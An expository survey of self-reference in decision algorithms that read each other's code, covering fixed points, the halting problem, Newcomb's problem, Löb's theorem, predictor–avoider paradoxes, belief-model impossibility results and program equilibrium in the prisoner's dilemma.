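# Paradoxes of self-reference in decision algorithms that reason about one another

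## How two programs' choices can depend on each other

A decision algorithm takes in a description of a situation and returns an action. The description usually covers things that do not depend on the action, such as prices or the weather. It may also cover a second decision algorithm, which may itself be working from a description of the first. Each then needs the other's output to determine its own. Logicians have studied this kind of circular dependence in language since antiquity, most famously in the liar sentence ("This sentence is not true"), and philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists have encountered it in the theory of choice since the 1960s. Some of these circular problems have no consistent solution and others have several, and the standard theory of rational decision has no rule for either case.

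This kind of circular dependence requires each party to be able to examine how the other makes decisions. Programs can do this easily because one can read another's source code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, extend the idea to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws before dealing with it.

### Copying, opposing and ignoring

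Suppose two programs, A and B, each receive the other's source code and return either C for "cooperate" or D for "defect". Each program is a single line: "return what the other returns", "return the opposite of what the other returns", or "return C". The programs are mutually dependent when each one's output depends on the other's. A consistent solution, or fixed point, is a pair of outputs that satisfies both lines.

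| Program A | Program B | Consistent solutions (A's output first) |
|---|---|---|
| copies B | copies A | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| copies B | does the opposite of A | none |
| copies B | always returns C | (C, C) |

To check the middle row, suppose A returns C. A copies B, so B also returns C. But B does the opposite of A, so B returns D, which is a contradiction. Supposing A returns D leads to a contradiction in the same way.

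If there are two actions, C and D, and each program's line looks only at the other's output, every line is one of four functions: copy, oppose, always C, or always D. Applying B's line to an output of A, and then A's line to the result, is also equivalent to one of these four functions. A consistent solution is an output of A that this process leaves unchanged. Copying leaves both outputs unchanged, opposing leaves neither, and a constant leaves exactly one. Of the sixteen possible pairs of lines, the twelve that contain a constant have one solution. Two copiers have two solutions, as do two opposers, where one returns C and the other D. The remaining two pairs, which combine a copier with an opposer, have none.

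Sentences behave similarly. "This sentence is true" can be true or false without contradiction, like the two copiers. The postcard paradox, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), is like the copier against the opposer. The front of the card reads "the sentence on the back side is true" and the back reads "the sentence on the front side is false".

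One could try to define the result of an encounter as its consistent solution, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) roughly do in *Program equilibrium*. They write strategies as decision trees whose branches carry conditions on what the other players do, and they count an outcome as coherent if all of each player's decisions meet the conditions in that player's own program. They identify a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome, but in general, deciding whether any exists is NP-complete, which means as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) make the more basic objection that many interesting cases have several consistent solutions, or fixed points, or none at all, so the approach does not amount to an algorithm. An outsider can check whether a finished pair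 of outputs is consistent, but the programs still have to produce those outputs one step at a time.

### Programs that know their own code, and programs that never stop

Program A needs its own text to compute what B returns when B faces A. Pasting a copy of A's text into itself can't work, because a text that contained all of itself plus anything else would be longer than itself. Programmers solve this with a quine, a program that prints its own source. An English version is `print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"`. Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation.

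Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 applies to any computable procedure that takes a program's text and some further input. It states that there is a program that does, on every input, what the procedure would do if given that input and the program's own text. A programmer can therefore use "my source code" in a program like any other expression.

The obvious way to build a copier is to run the opponent on the copier's own text and return the result. This finishes at once against "return C", but it never finishes against a second copier, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on, with each run waiting on the one inside it. Barasz and colleagues note this regress, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, concentrate on programs that look for proofs because of it. A copier also loops against an opposer, so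 you can't tell from an endless run whether a pair has two consistent solutions or none.

A more careful program could not, in general, detect the loop before entering it. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that the halting problem is unsolvable, which means that no program H can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. If H existed, it could be used to build a program G that takes the text of any program X and runs H to check whether X stops when given its own text. G then loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When G is given its own text, an output of "yes" means that G should stop, but G loops, and an output of "no" means that G should loop, but G stops. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

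G is a diagonal program, built to do the opposite of whatever a given predictor outputs about it. The theorem doesn't rule out correct predictions in particular cases, and it is easy to write a program that can recognize a simple copier and respond sensibly. A time limit also guarantees an answer. But a program that stops after a million steps and returns D has not determined what its opponent does, and if the opponent also has a time limit, the result may depend on which program reaches its limit first.

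### What the players stand to win

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately between C and D. Duclaux and colleagues use these payoffs (row player first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. Because defecting is better in both cases, game theorists say that D dominates C. Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each when they could have had 2 each.

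The dominance argument holds the other player's action fixed while one's own varies. This is a mistake against a copier, because the copier's action changes with the submitted program's. Submitting "return D" gets 0, and submitting "return C" gets 2. The payoff table includes an extra unit for defecting, but nobody can get it against a copier.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, raises the same difficulty with a single chooser. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both. Before the choice, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

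Dominance reasoning favors taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Yet players who take only the opaque box usually get $1,000,000. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the player makes, taking one box yields p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher average when p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Philosophers have never agreed on which argument the player should follow.

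The predictor in Newcomb's problem need not be mysterious if the player is a deterministic program. A predictor that has the program's source code can work out what the program returns, provided that the program stops. Barasz and colleagues call the prisoner's dilemma with an exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem, with the opponent in place of the predictor and the opponent's cooperation in place of the million dollars.

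### What expected-utility theory takes for granted

The standard theory of decision under uncertainty tells an agent to choose the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ Pr(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is how good the outcome is for the agent, and Pr(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. Two assumptions are at work in the formula, and both fail when another program computes the agent's act.

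The probability axioms assume logical omniscience. They give probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to find, so an agent whose beliefs obey them already knows all the consequences of what it knows. What a deterministic program returns on a given input is such a consequence, just as the product of two large numbers is. A logically omniscient agent that had its opponent's source code would therefore be certain of the opponent's action without computing anything. An actual program has to compute that action, and when the two programs' choices depend on each other, part of the computation is finding out what it will itself return.

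The other assumption is that the agent's own act is a free variable, which the agent can set to C or D to see what follows. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have turned out worse.

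An agent that fully satisfied the first assumption would break the second. Suppose it knows its own source code and all its logical consequences. Then it knows what it will do, say C, and Pr(D) = 0. The formula uses Pr(o | D), which is Pr(o and D) divided by Pr(D), or zero divided by zero.

An agent that sometimes acts at random avoids dividing by zero when it evaluates its options, but it can still evaluate them badly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because it would be broken if it turned right, it expects turning right to go terribly and keeps turning left for a bad reason. An agent can also avoid dividing by zero by holding its opponent's action fixed while varying its own, but if the opponent copies it, this gives the same wrong payoffs as the dominance argument. Agents that deduce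 the results of their actions can fail too. Given a choice between 5 and 10 dollars, such an agent can prove that taking the 10 would get it nothing, and so take the 5.

### Peano Arithmetic and the box

We can find out what a program does by reasoning about its code as well as by running it. Reading "return C" is enough to know the result, and a short argument proves that two naive copiers never stop, which running them could not. A program that reasons about programs in this way needs a formal theory to reason in, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction.

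Peano arithmetic (PA) is only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as a string of digits. Programs can be coded the same way. "Program A returns C when it receives the text of B" and "this number encodes a valid proof of that sentence" can therefore be written as statements of arithmetic. For any sentence P, □P (read "box P") is the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a PA proof of P, and □ₖP is the statement that P has a PA proof of at most k symbols.

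The notation PA ⊢ P looks similar to □P, but it is a statement made from outside PA that a PA proof of P exists. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that □P is a sentence that can itself appear inside a PA proof. Duclaux and colleagues also warn against confusing the absence of a proof of P, a proof that P is false, and a proof that P has no proof. If PA proves only true statements, either of these two proofs guarantees that P has no proof, but the absence of a proof of P doesn't guarantee that either exists.

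### Löb's theorem

Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, so □P → P, "if P has a proof, then P", is true for every sentence P. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P.

Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. It is, because PA proves □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. This differs from how H looks at first, since it resembles "This sentence is true", which could be either true or false.

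The proof needs three facts about the box, which hold for all sentences X and Y:

- (a) If PA ⊢ X, then PA ⊢ □X. When PA proves something, it can also prove that it is provable.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Proofs of "if X, then Y" and of X combine into a proof of Y.
- (c) PA ⊢ □X → □□X. PA can verify fact (a) for itself.

It also needs the diagonal lemma, the counterpart for sentences of a quine. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself has that property. The philosopher Graham Priest gives the derivation line by line in Inference (2021), and the version here is slightly condensed. Assume that PA ⊢ □P → P.

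1. Use the diagonal lemma to build a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). In words, L amounts to "if L is provable, then P".
2. PA ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)). The left-to-right half of step 1 is a theorem, so by (a) PA also proves that it is provable.
3. PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P). This is (b), applied twice. Given a proof of L and a proof that L is provable, one could chain them into a proof of P.
4. PA ⊢ □L → □□L. This is (c). The second ingredient in step 3 comes free with the first.
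5. PA ⊢ □L → □P. By steps 3 and 4, a proof of L is enough to yield a proof of P.
6. PA ⊢ □L → P. The assumption □P → P leads from "P is provable" to P. The argument uses the assumption only here.
7. PA ⊢ L. Step 6 is word for word what L amounts to, so the right-to-left half of step 1 delivers L.
8. PA ⊢ □L, by (a), since step 7 has just proved L.
9. PA ⊢ P, from steps 6 and 8.

The steps convert any proof of □P → P into a proof of P, and none of them is circular. Many readers still find the result hard to accept, largely because of the odd sentence L. Critch and colleagues restate the argument in words, with "the agents will cooperate" in place of P. They concede that L is abstract and hard to relate to the agents, and ask whether a proof that refers directly to itself could replace it. *Open technical problem* also requests such a proof, and explains the theorem as a rule about prophecies: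 if people believe that believing a certain prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, is a special case of Löb's theorem. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* derives it by taking P to be 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1.

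The same reasoning covers every other sentence. Suppose PA proved that some X has no proof. An implication with a false first half is true, so PA would also prove □X → X, and hence X, and by (a) that X has a proof after all. A consistent PA therefore never proves that a sentence is unprovable. If one program searches through all PA proofs and succeeds, a second program can confirm the success inside PA, but if the search is bound to fail, the second program cannot confirm the failure there. If the search is limited to proofs of at most k symbols, its failure is a finite fact that can be proved in PA, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that this proof may itself take more than k symbols.

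### Why provability escapes Curry's paradox

Haskell Curry published a paradox in 1942 whose reasoning is nearly the same as Löb's, with truth in place of provability. Let F be any claim, such as Priest's example, "Julius Caesar was a frog". Let K be the sentence "if K is true, then F". A sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes, which logicians call the T-schema. So K is true if and only if (if K is true, then F). From left to right, this means that if K is true, then (if K is true, then F). The repeated condition is redundant, so if K is true, then F. This is the right side of the equivalence, so K is true. Therefore F is true.

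L is K with "true" replaced by "provable". The two derivations diverge at step 6, where Löb has shown that a proof of L would yield a proof of P. To get from there to P itself, he needs □P → P. The corresponding step for truth, from "F is true" to F, is always available because the T-schema supplies it for every sentence. For provability, the implication has to be established for the particular P in question. PA does not prove it for every P. If it did, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and Löb's argument would then yield a proof of 0 = 1, making PA inconsistent. Löb's argument thus proves P only when □P → P has already been proved, while Curry's proves every sentence. Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth shows that any theory containing basic arithmetic and the full T-schema is inconsistent, so arithmetic cannot define its own truth, although it can define its own provability.

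Priest is not satisfied with this standard account. The instances of the T-schema that logicians give up are supposed to be untrue, whereas every instance of □P → P is true and merely lacks a proof, and a theory of arithmetic should ideally prove the truths of arithmetic. Some theories do prove all the truths of arithmetic, but they also contain contradictions. They use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and in which one of the most basic rules of inference, the step from "if X, then Y" and X to Y, can fail. Löb's proof breaks down in these theories, and Priest reports that nobody knows whether they prove Henkin's sentence. The work on programs that reason about each other has stayed with classical logic and PA.

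The implication that Löb's theorem requires can come from a program's source code. Consider a program that searches PA for a proof of the sentence P, "this program returns C", and returns C if it finds one. PA can represent how the code runs, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it then proves P, so the search succeeds and the program returns C. A program that tried to copy its own output by running itself would never stop. If the program instead searched for a proof that it returns D, and returned D on finding one, it would return D. Both outputs are equally consistent, and the choice of which proof to search for determines which one the program returns. In an introduction that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire describes the theorem as the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as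 part of the universe. FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, extends the construction to two programs.

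## Proofs that mutual prediction can fail, 1965 to 2006

### An agent who copies the prediction

In the 1960s philosophers debated whether a person who has all of a predictor's information can always prove the predictor wrong. Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, held that some choices are unpredictable in principle, even if determinism is true and the predictor has every relevant fact. His example is a person he calls a contrapredictive, who wants above all to falsify the prediction. This person values going unpredicted more than the difference in value between the best and worst options.

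Scriven assumes that the contrapredictive can choose between at least two options, knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what follows from it before having to choose. Suppose the information implies that this person will choose option A. The person draws the same conclusion and chooses something else, so the prediction is false. The predictor's information therefore either implies no prediction about the choice or contains an error.

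Psychologists already knew that telling someone a prediction about them can make it false. For example, a bad driver who is refused insurance may start driving more carefully. In Scriven's case, keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person can recompute it. A third party watching the two could still predict the outcome if the person lacked the third party's information or didn't mind being predicted by them. Scriven adds that someone with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors at once, because they need an option that nobody predicted. He also notes that a computer would do as well as a person, because the motive is easy to program.

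### Why the two cannot both finish

David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, defend Scriven against a frequent reply, that the predictor should work out a prediction and then reverse it. The reversal is part of the predictor's calculation, so the other party, whom they call the avoider, copies that too. Their own objection is that Scriven assumes both parties have time to finish their calculations, even though the predictor has to take account of the avoider's calculation to predict the avoider, who has to duplicate the predictor's calculation to avoid being predicted. They call this unstated assumption the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it.

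Some invented step counts show the difficulty. Say that each party needs ten steps more than the other uses, because it has to go through the other's calculation and then act on the result. If the predictor uses p steps and the avoider uses a, both finish only if p = a + 10 and a = p + 10. Then p = p + 20, which no number satisfies. What happens depends on the limits:

| Predictor's limit | Avoider's limit | Result |
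|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 500 steps | The avoider runs out at 500. The predictor finishes at 510 and is right. |
| 500 steps | 1,000 steps | The predictor runs out at 500 and guesses. The avoider finishes at 510 and does the opposite. |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Neither finishes, and both have to guess. |

A cleverer method than step-by-step copying would change these numbers but not the conclusion. With perfect information and enough time, a predictor would be right and an avoider would make the prediction wrong, so they can't both have enough time. Lewis and Richardson conclude that Scriven had refuted his own hidden premise that they could.

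They also explain why the premise is easy to miss. For any given avoider, some predictor has enough time to finish, and for any given predictor, some avoider does. The summary "both can in principle finish" can be misread to mean that both could finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted to establish the stronger claim that there is a single avoider no predictor can predict.

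Scriven could get the stronger claim by letting the avoider calculate for as long as it needs, but then the predictor may do the same. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, but the argument has just ruled out both finishing. So neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

A predictor that has to display its answer can fail even with unlimited time to calculate. A lamp can be connected to the display so that it lights when the display reads "dark" and stays dark when the display reads "lit". The lamp calculates nothing, but neither reading would be correct, even if the predictor has a complete description of the wiring. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers revived the paradox with a case in which one part of a deterministic universe has to predict whether another part, such as a voter in a referendum, will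 choose 0 or 1. They distinguish an observer outside the universe, who could in principle predict everything in it, from a predictor embedded in it, whose prediction is one of the events that the choice may depend on. On their account, determinism guarantees only that the outside observer can succeed. Two programs that read each other's code are both embedded in this sense.

### Players as Turing machines

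Game theorists approached the problem through the concept of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own action, but the definition doesn't explain how the players work out what to do. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, counted at least ten rival notions of equilibrium with a serious claim to be the right one for certain games. In the second part, Binmore (1988) examined what it takes to model rational players as computing machines.

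The usual model of a player is a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape to work on. Each player's machine reads the other's program. Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) sets out the main results and traces many of the ideas to Binmore and Luca Anderlini. Anderlini showed in 1990 that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice.

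The underlying argument is diagonal. Let P be any program that takes the text of a program X and always halts with C or D, its prediction of what X returns on reading P. The diagonal program V works as follows:

1. V takes in the text of P.
2. V runs P on V's own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes available.
3. P halts, by assumption, and outputs C or D.
4. V returns the other letter.

In step 3, P outputs its prediction of what V returns on reading P, and V returns the opposite. So no program that always halts can correctly predict every program that can read it.

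V's text does not mention P, and the same V defeats every predictor that always halts, so V is the single avoider that Scriven wanted. V escapes Lewis and Richardson's objection because it has no step limit of its own but still halts against these predictors, needing only slightly more time than they do. When V meets the simple copier, which Rubinstein treats as another kind of predictor, neither program stops, as Lewis and Richardson warned, although the copier never gives a wrong answer.

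A predictor must therefore sometimes give no answer or a wrong one, at least if neither program can choose at random. This does not make any particular program hard to predict. Another program Q can easily compute even V's response to P by running P on V and reversing the answer. V makes Q wrong only if Q predicts V's response to Q itself.

### When a best reply is computable

A player mainly needs a good reply, which in some games it can choose without predicting its opponent. If one action is best whatever the opponent does, a program can return that action. In other games, the result depends on what a player does if its machine never halts, which ordinary game theory leaves out. Rubinstein gives each player a default action for this case.

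If the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a machine that makes a best reply to every possible opponent. It runs the opponent's machine on its own text and, if that run halts, returns a best reply to the result. If the run doesn't halt, neither player's machine halts, so both players take their default actions, which are best replies to each other.

With other defaults there may be no such machine. In one of Rubinstein's games, player 1 chooses among three actions and player 2 between two, and the default of both is b. Player 1's payoffs are:

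| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 2 |

Player 1's best reply to a is a, and to b is c. But player 2 can use a machine that runs player 1's machine and returns b if the result is a, and a if the result is c. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of 2, or 0 instead of 3. If player 1's machine never halts, player 1 plays b, which is worse than a against either action. So no machine player 1 can use makes a best reply to this opponent.

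This trick sometimes lowers player 2's own payoff. In Rubinstein's full table, player 2 gets only 2 by answering a with b, but would have got 3 by answering with a. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that it helps to exclude opponents that hurt themselves to confuse others. A program can act rationally if the games come from a natural class of solvable games and its opponents also use rational algorithms, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rationality is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which opponents to allow for.

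The difficulty persists when players meet repeatedly. Earlier work had often modeled them as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but finding it may take a more powerful machine. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, found that this problem remains when the players are Turing machines. Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, found that best replies can be uncomputable even in games whose equilibria are computable, although approximate equilibria and error-prone replies remain computable. Rubinstein doubts that any of this is the main obstacle to rationality for real players, and expects more interesting difficulties from ordinary limits on time, machine size and the ability to observe.

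### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, the philosopher Haim Gaifman (1999) restricts what an agent may count as a reason. In one of his puzzles, Adam may take either one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total. Mr. Z., a perfect reasoner whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a further $100 if he acts irrationally, which here means taking one option while believing that the other would be better.

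Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam considers doing that to get the bonus. But if he expects to end up with $110, taking one box is rational and forfeits the bonus. The same thing happens when he considers taking two boxes as the irrational choice, so whichever option he settles on, the other looks better.

Gaifman argues that Adam should ignore the promise and take the $20. The promise is meaningful, since an outsider could check afterwards whether Adam had earned the bonus, and Adam might earn it by acting on a whim. But he cannot use it as a reason while deliberating. Gaifman's general principle, which he calls acyclicity, is that an agent's reasons may refer to the available options but not to the agent's own choosing among them. So agents should not use estimates of how likely they are to choose an option when deciding whether to choose it.

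In the prisoner's dilemma, the principle rules out the popular argument that a player should cooperate with a twin because "we reason alike, so if I choose C for this reason, he will too". Gaifman points out that this argument undermines itself, because if the twin does choose C for that reason, the player does better by choosing D. Similarity alone doesn't make two choices depend on each other, just as identical coins tossed in separate rooms can land differently. Gaifman accepts an argument from independent facts that make it likely that both players will choose the same way. One such fact would be that the opponent's code reads "return what the other returns".

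The principle does not settle Newcomb's problem. An agent who judges that the choice has no bearing on the opaque box's contents has to treat the two as independent, and so takes both boxes. Gaifman asks whether anyone could keep to that judgment after watching many players take one box and get rich.

He also makes an exception that matters for programs that read each other. An agent may consider its own choosing as something another person has beliefs about, as when someone meets a friend at the airport so that the friend will know they came. An opponent's prediction appears to fall under the same exception. If so, the principle removes Adam's puzzle but still permits mutual prediction.

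### What Ann believes that Bob assumes

Game theorists also explain choices by the players' beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and some of their results require a model in which every possible belief occurs. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, showed that such a model cannot exist if the players can use all of first-order logic, the standard language of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". They start from this sentence:

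*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

A person's assumption is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she takes Bob to assume is true, so in her view his assumption is right. If she doesn't, then what she takes him to assume is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

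The formal proof does not use the word "wrong". It uses a belief model, which has a set of states for Ann and another for Bob. Each state "sees" one or more of the other player's states, which are the ones a player in that state considers possible. A player believes a statement if it holds in every state that the player's own state sees, and assumes it if the player's state sees exactly the states in which it holds.

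Let D be the set of Ann's states that see only states of Bob's that do not see them back. Suppose one of Ann's states, x, believes that Bob assumes D. Then every state that x sees must see exactly the states in D.

- If x is in D, take any state y that x sees. By the definition of D, y does not see x. But y sees everything in D, so it does see x.
- If x is not in D, then x sees some y that sees x. But y sees only states in D, so x is in D.

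No such x can exist. A belief model has a gap if some statement about one player is true in some state but the other player never assumes it. A further lemma shows that a model without gaps would have to contain such an x, so every belief model has a gap.

The contradiction depends on negation, which the definition of D uses in "do not see them back". Brandenburger and Keisler prove that complete models exist for a language that keeps "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes" but drops "not". In these models the players can express the opposite of D, that Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers hers possible, but they cannot express D itself. The contradiction also depends on "assumes", because there are models in which every possible statement is believed, though not necessarily assumed, in some state. It also requires two players, because a model can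 always contain every assumption Ann might make about Bob if it need not contain every assumption Bob might make about her.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain why negation has this effect. Let q(x) mean that Ann's state x sees some state that sees x back, so that D is "not q". In a complete model, any property p that the language can express has a state x₀ in which Ann believes that Bob assumes p. The same reasoning as in the two cases above shows that p(x₀) is true exactly when q(x₀) is. Take any operation O that turns one statement into another, and let p(x) be O(q(x)). Then q(x₀) is equivalent to O(q(x₀)), so it is a fixed point of O. A complete model therefore requires every operation in its language to have a fixed point. Negation has none, so a language that includes negation has no complete model, just as a copier and an opposer have no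 consistent pair of outputs.

Abramsky and Zvesper show that this is a two-person form of a lemma that William Lawvere published in 1969, which also covers Russell's paradox, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. They extend the result to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something. They also explain why dropping "not" helps. The remaining operations are monotone, meaning that making the input true never makes the output false, and monotone operations have a fixed point under fairly general conditions.

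Dropping negation guarantees consistent solutions by limiting what the players can express about each other. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether any logic can avoid the contradiction and still express what game theory needs, including rationality and belief in the other player's rationality.

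## Cooperation between programs that compare source code, 1984 to 2010

A copier and an opposer have no consistent solution because each one's output depends on the other's. A program that looks only at the other's source code can always return an action without predicting anything, because that code is complete before either program runs. In the 1980s two authors independently showed that such programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

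### A program that recognizes its own text

Preston McAfee described one in an unpublished article of 1984, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, presented another, and learned of McAfee's just before the paper went to print. Both follow the same rule:

```
CliqueBot, given the opponent's text:
    if the opponent's text is identical to my own text, return C
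    otherwise, return D
```

The name "CliqueBot" comes from *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, and refers to the clique of exact copies that cooperate with each other.

CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, which it can get the way a quine does. Howard's version has 37 lines of BASIC. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 hold the same text as stored data, and the last marks the end. The program compares its stored lines first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's stored data. Because it uses the same stored lines for both comparisons, they don't have to contain a copy of themselves.

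CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which also cooperates. The diagonal program V runs its opponent and returns the opposite action, so it can make any prediction of its own action false. This doesn't help V against CliqueBot, which returns D because their source code differs, without predicting what V will do. V then returns C and gets −1.

Howard imagined a tournament in which players never recognize each other as individuals but can read each other's programs. The idea of such players came from Binmore, who nevertheless considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. In Howard's payoffs, mutual defection is worth 1 to each player and mutual cooperation 2. If five copies of CliqueBot and five of "return D" enter, and each program plays every other once, each defector scores 1 in all nine of its games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot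 scores 13, with 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors.

Howard presents this as a model of the "we reason alike" argument for cooperating, which Anatol Rapoport made in 1966 and Gaifman later rejected. In Howard's tournament, the players' programs check whether they are alike, so the players don't have to assume it.

### Program equilibrium

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned the example into a general theory. Each player submits a program that can read all the others, and the actions the programs return determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions, so no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

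This definition works only if every program returns something. Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts, and gives a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. The language has a built-in instruction for comparing two programs' texts, so CliqueBot is a single line that cooperates if P1 = P2 and otherwise defects.

Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot finds a difference and returns D. The deviating player then gets 0 by defecting, −1 by cooperating, and an expected payoff in between by choosing at random. All of these are less than 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

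Dominance reasoning fails here for the same reason as against a copier: changing the submitted text changes what the opponent returns.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same threat can enforce many other agreements. How much it can enforce depends on how severely the other players can punish someone who breaks the agreement. Player i's threat point is

vᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) of max (over player i's actions) of player i's expected payoff,

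where the others may randomize, each independently. This is what player i gets when the others choose the strategies that hurt i most and i replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0 for both players. A combination of strategies is individually rational if it gives every player at least their threat point.

Tennenholtz's theorem states that the payoffs available in program equilibrium are exactly those of the individually rational combinations of strategies. To show that any such combination can be an equilibrium, he constructs one program for everybody:

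1. The text lists the agreed strategy for each player. It also lists, for each player i, the strategies with which the others can hold i down to vᵢ.
2. When the program runs on behalf of player j, it compares its text with every other player's.
3. If player i's text differs, it plays j's part in punishing i.
4. If all the texts match, it plays j's agreed strategy.

A player who alone submits a different text gets at most vᵢ, and the agreement gives at least that much, so nobody gains by deviating. The converse also holds for two players. No equilibrium can give either player less than the threat point, because each can guarantee it by submitting a program that ignores the opponent and plays a fixed mixture of actions.

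Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games, in which players punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs that compare source code punish it in the same round, because they detect it in the code before anyone acts.

The theorem covers lopsided agreements as well as fair ones. Suppose that under the text, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then averages 0.5 and player 2 averages 2.5. Player 1 can't do better by switching alone, because any other text would give player 1 at most 0.

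### Commitments, and who tosses the coin

In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues treat programs as one kind of commitment device, along with contracts, lawyers and newspaper advertisements. Their examples show why conditional commitments need care. If two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. They also give the examples of two copiers and of a copier against an opposer.

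Their solution is to let a device respond to the other device but not to the action that device produces. Each advertisement would consist of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both retailers post $500 and undertake to undercut the competitor's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. The formal model has a set of devices for each player and a function that assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices. The function gives the outcome directly, so nobody has to search for a consistent solution.

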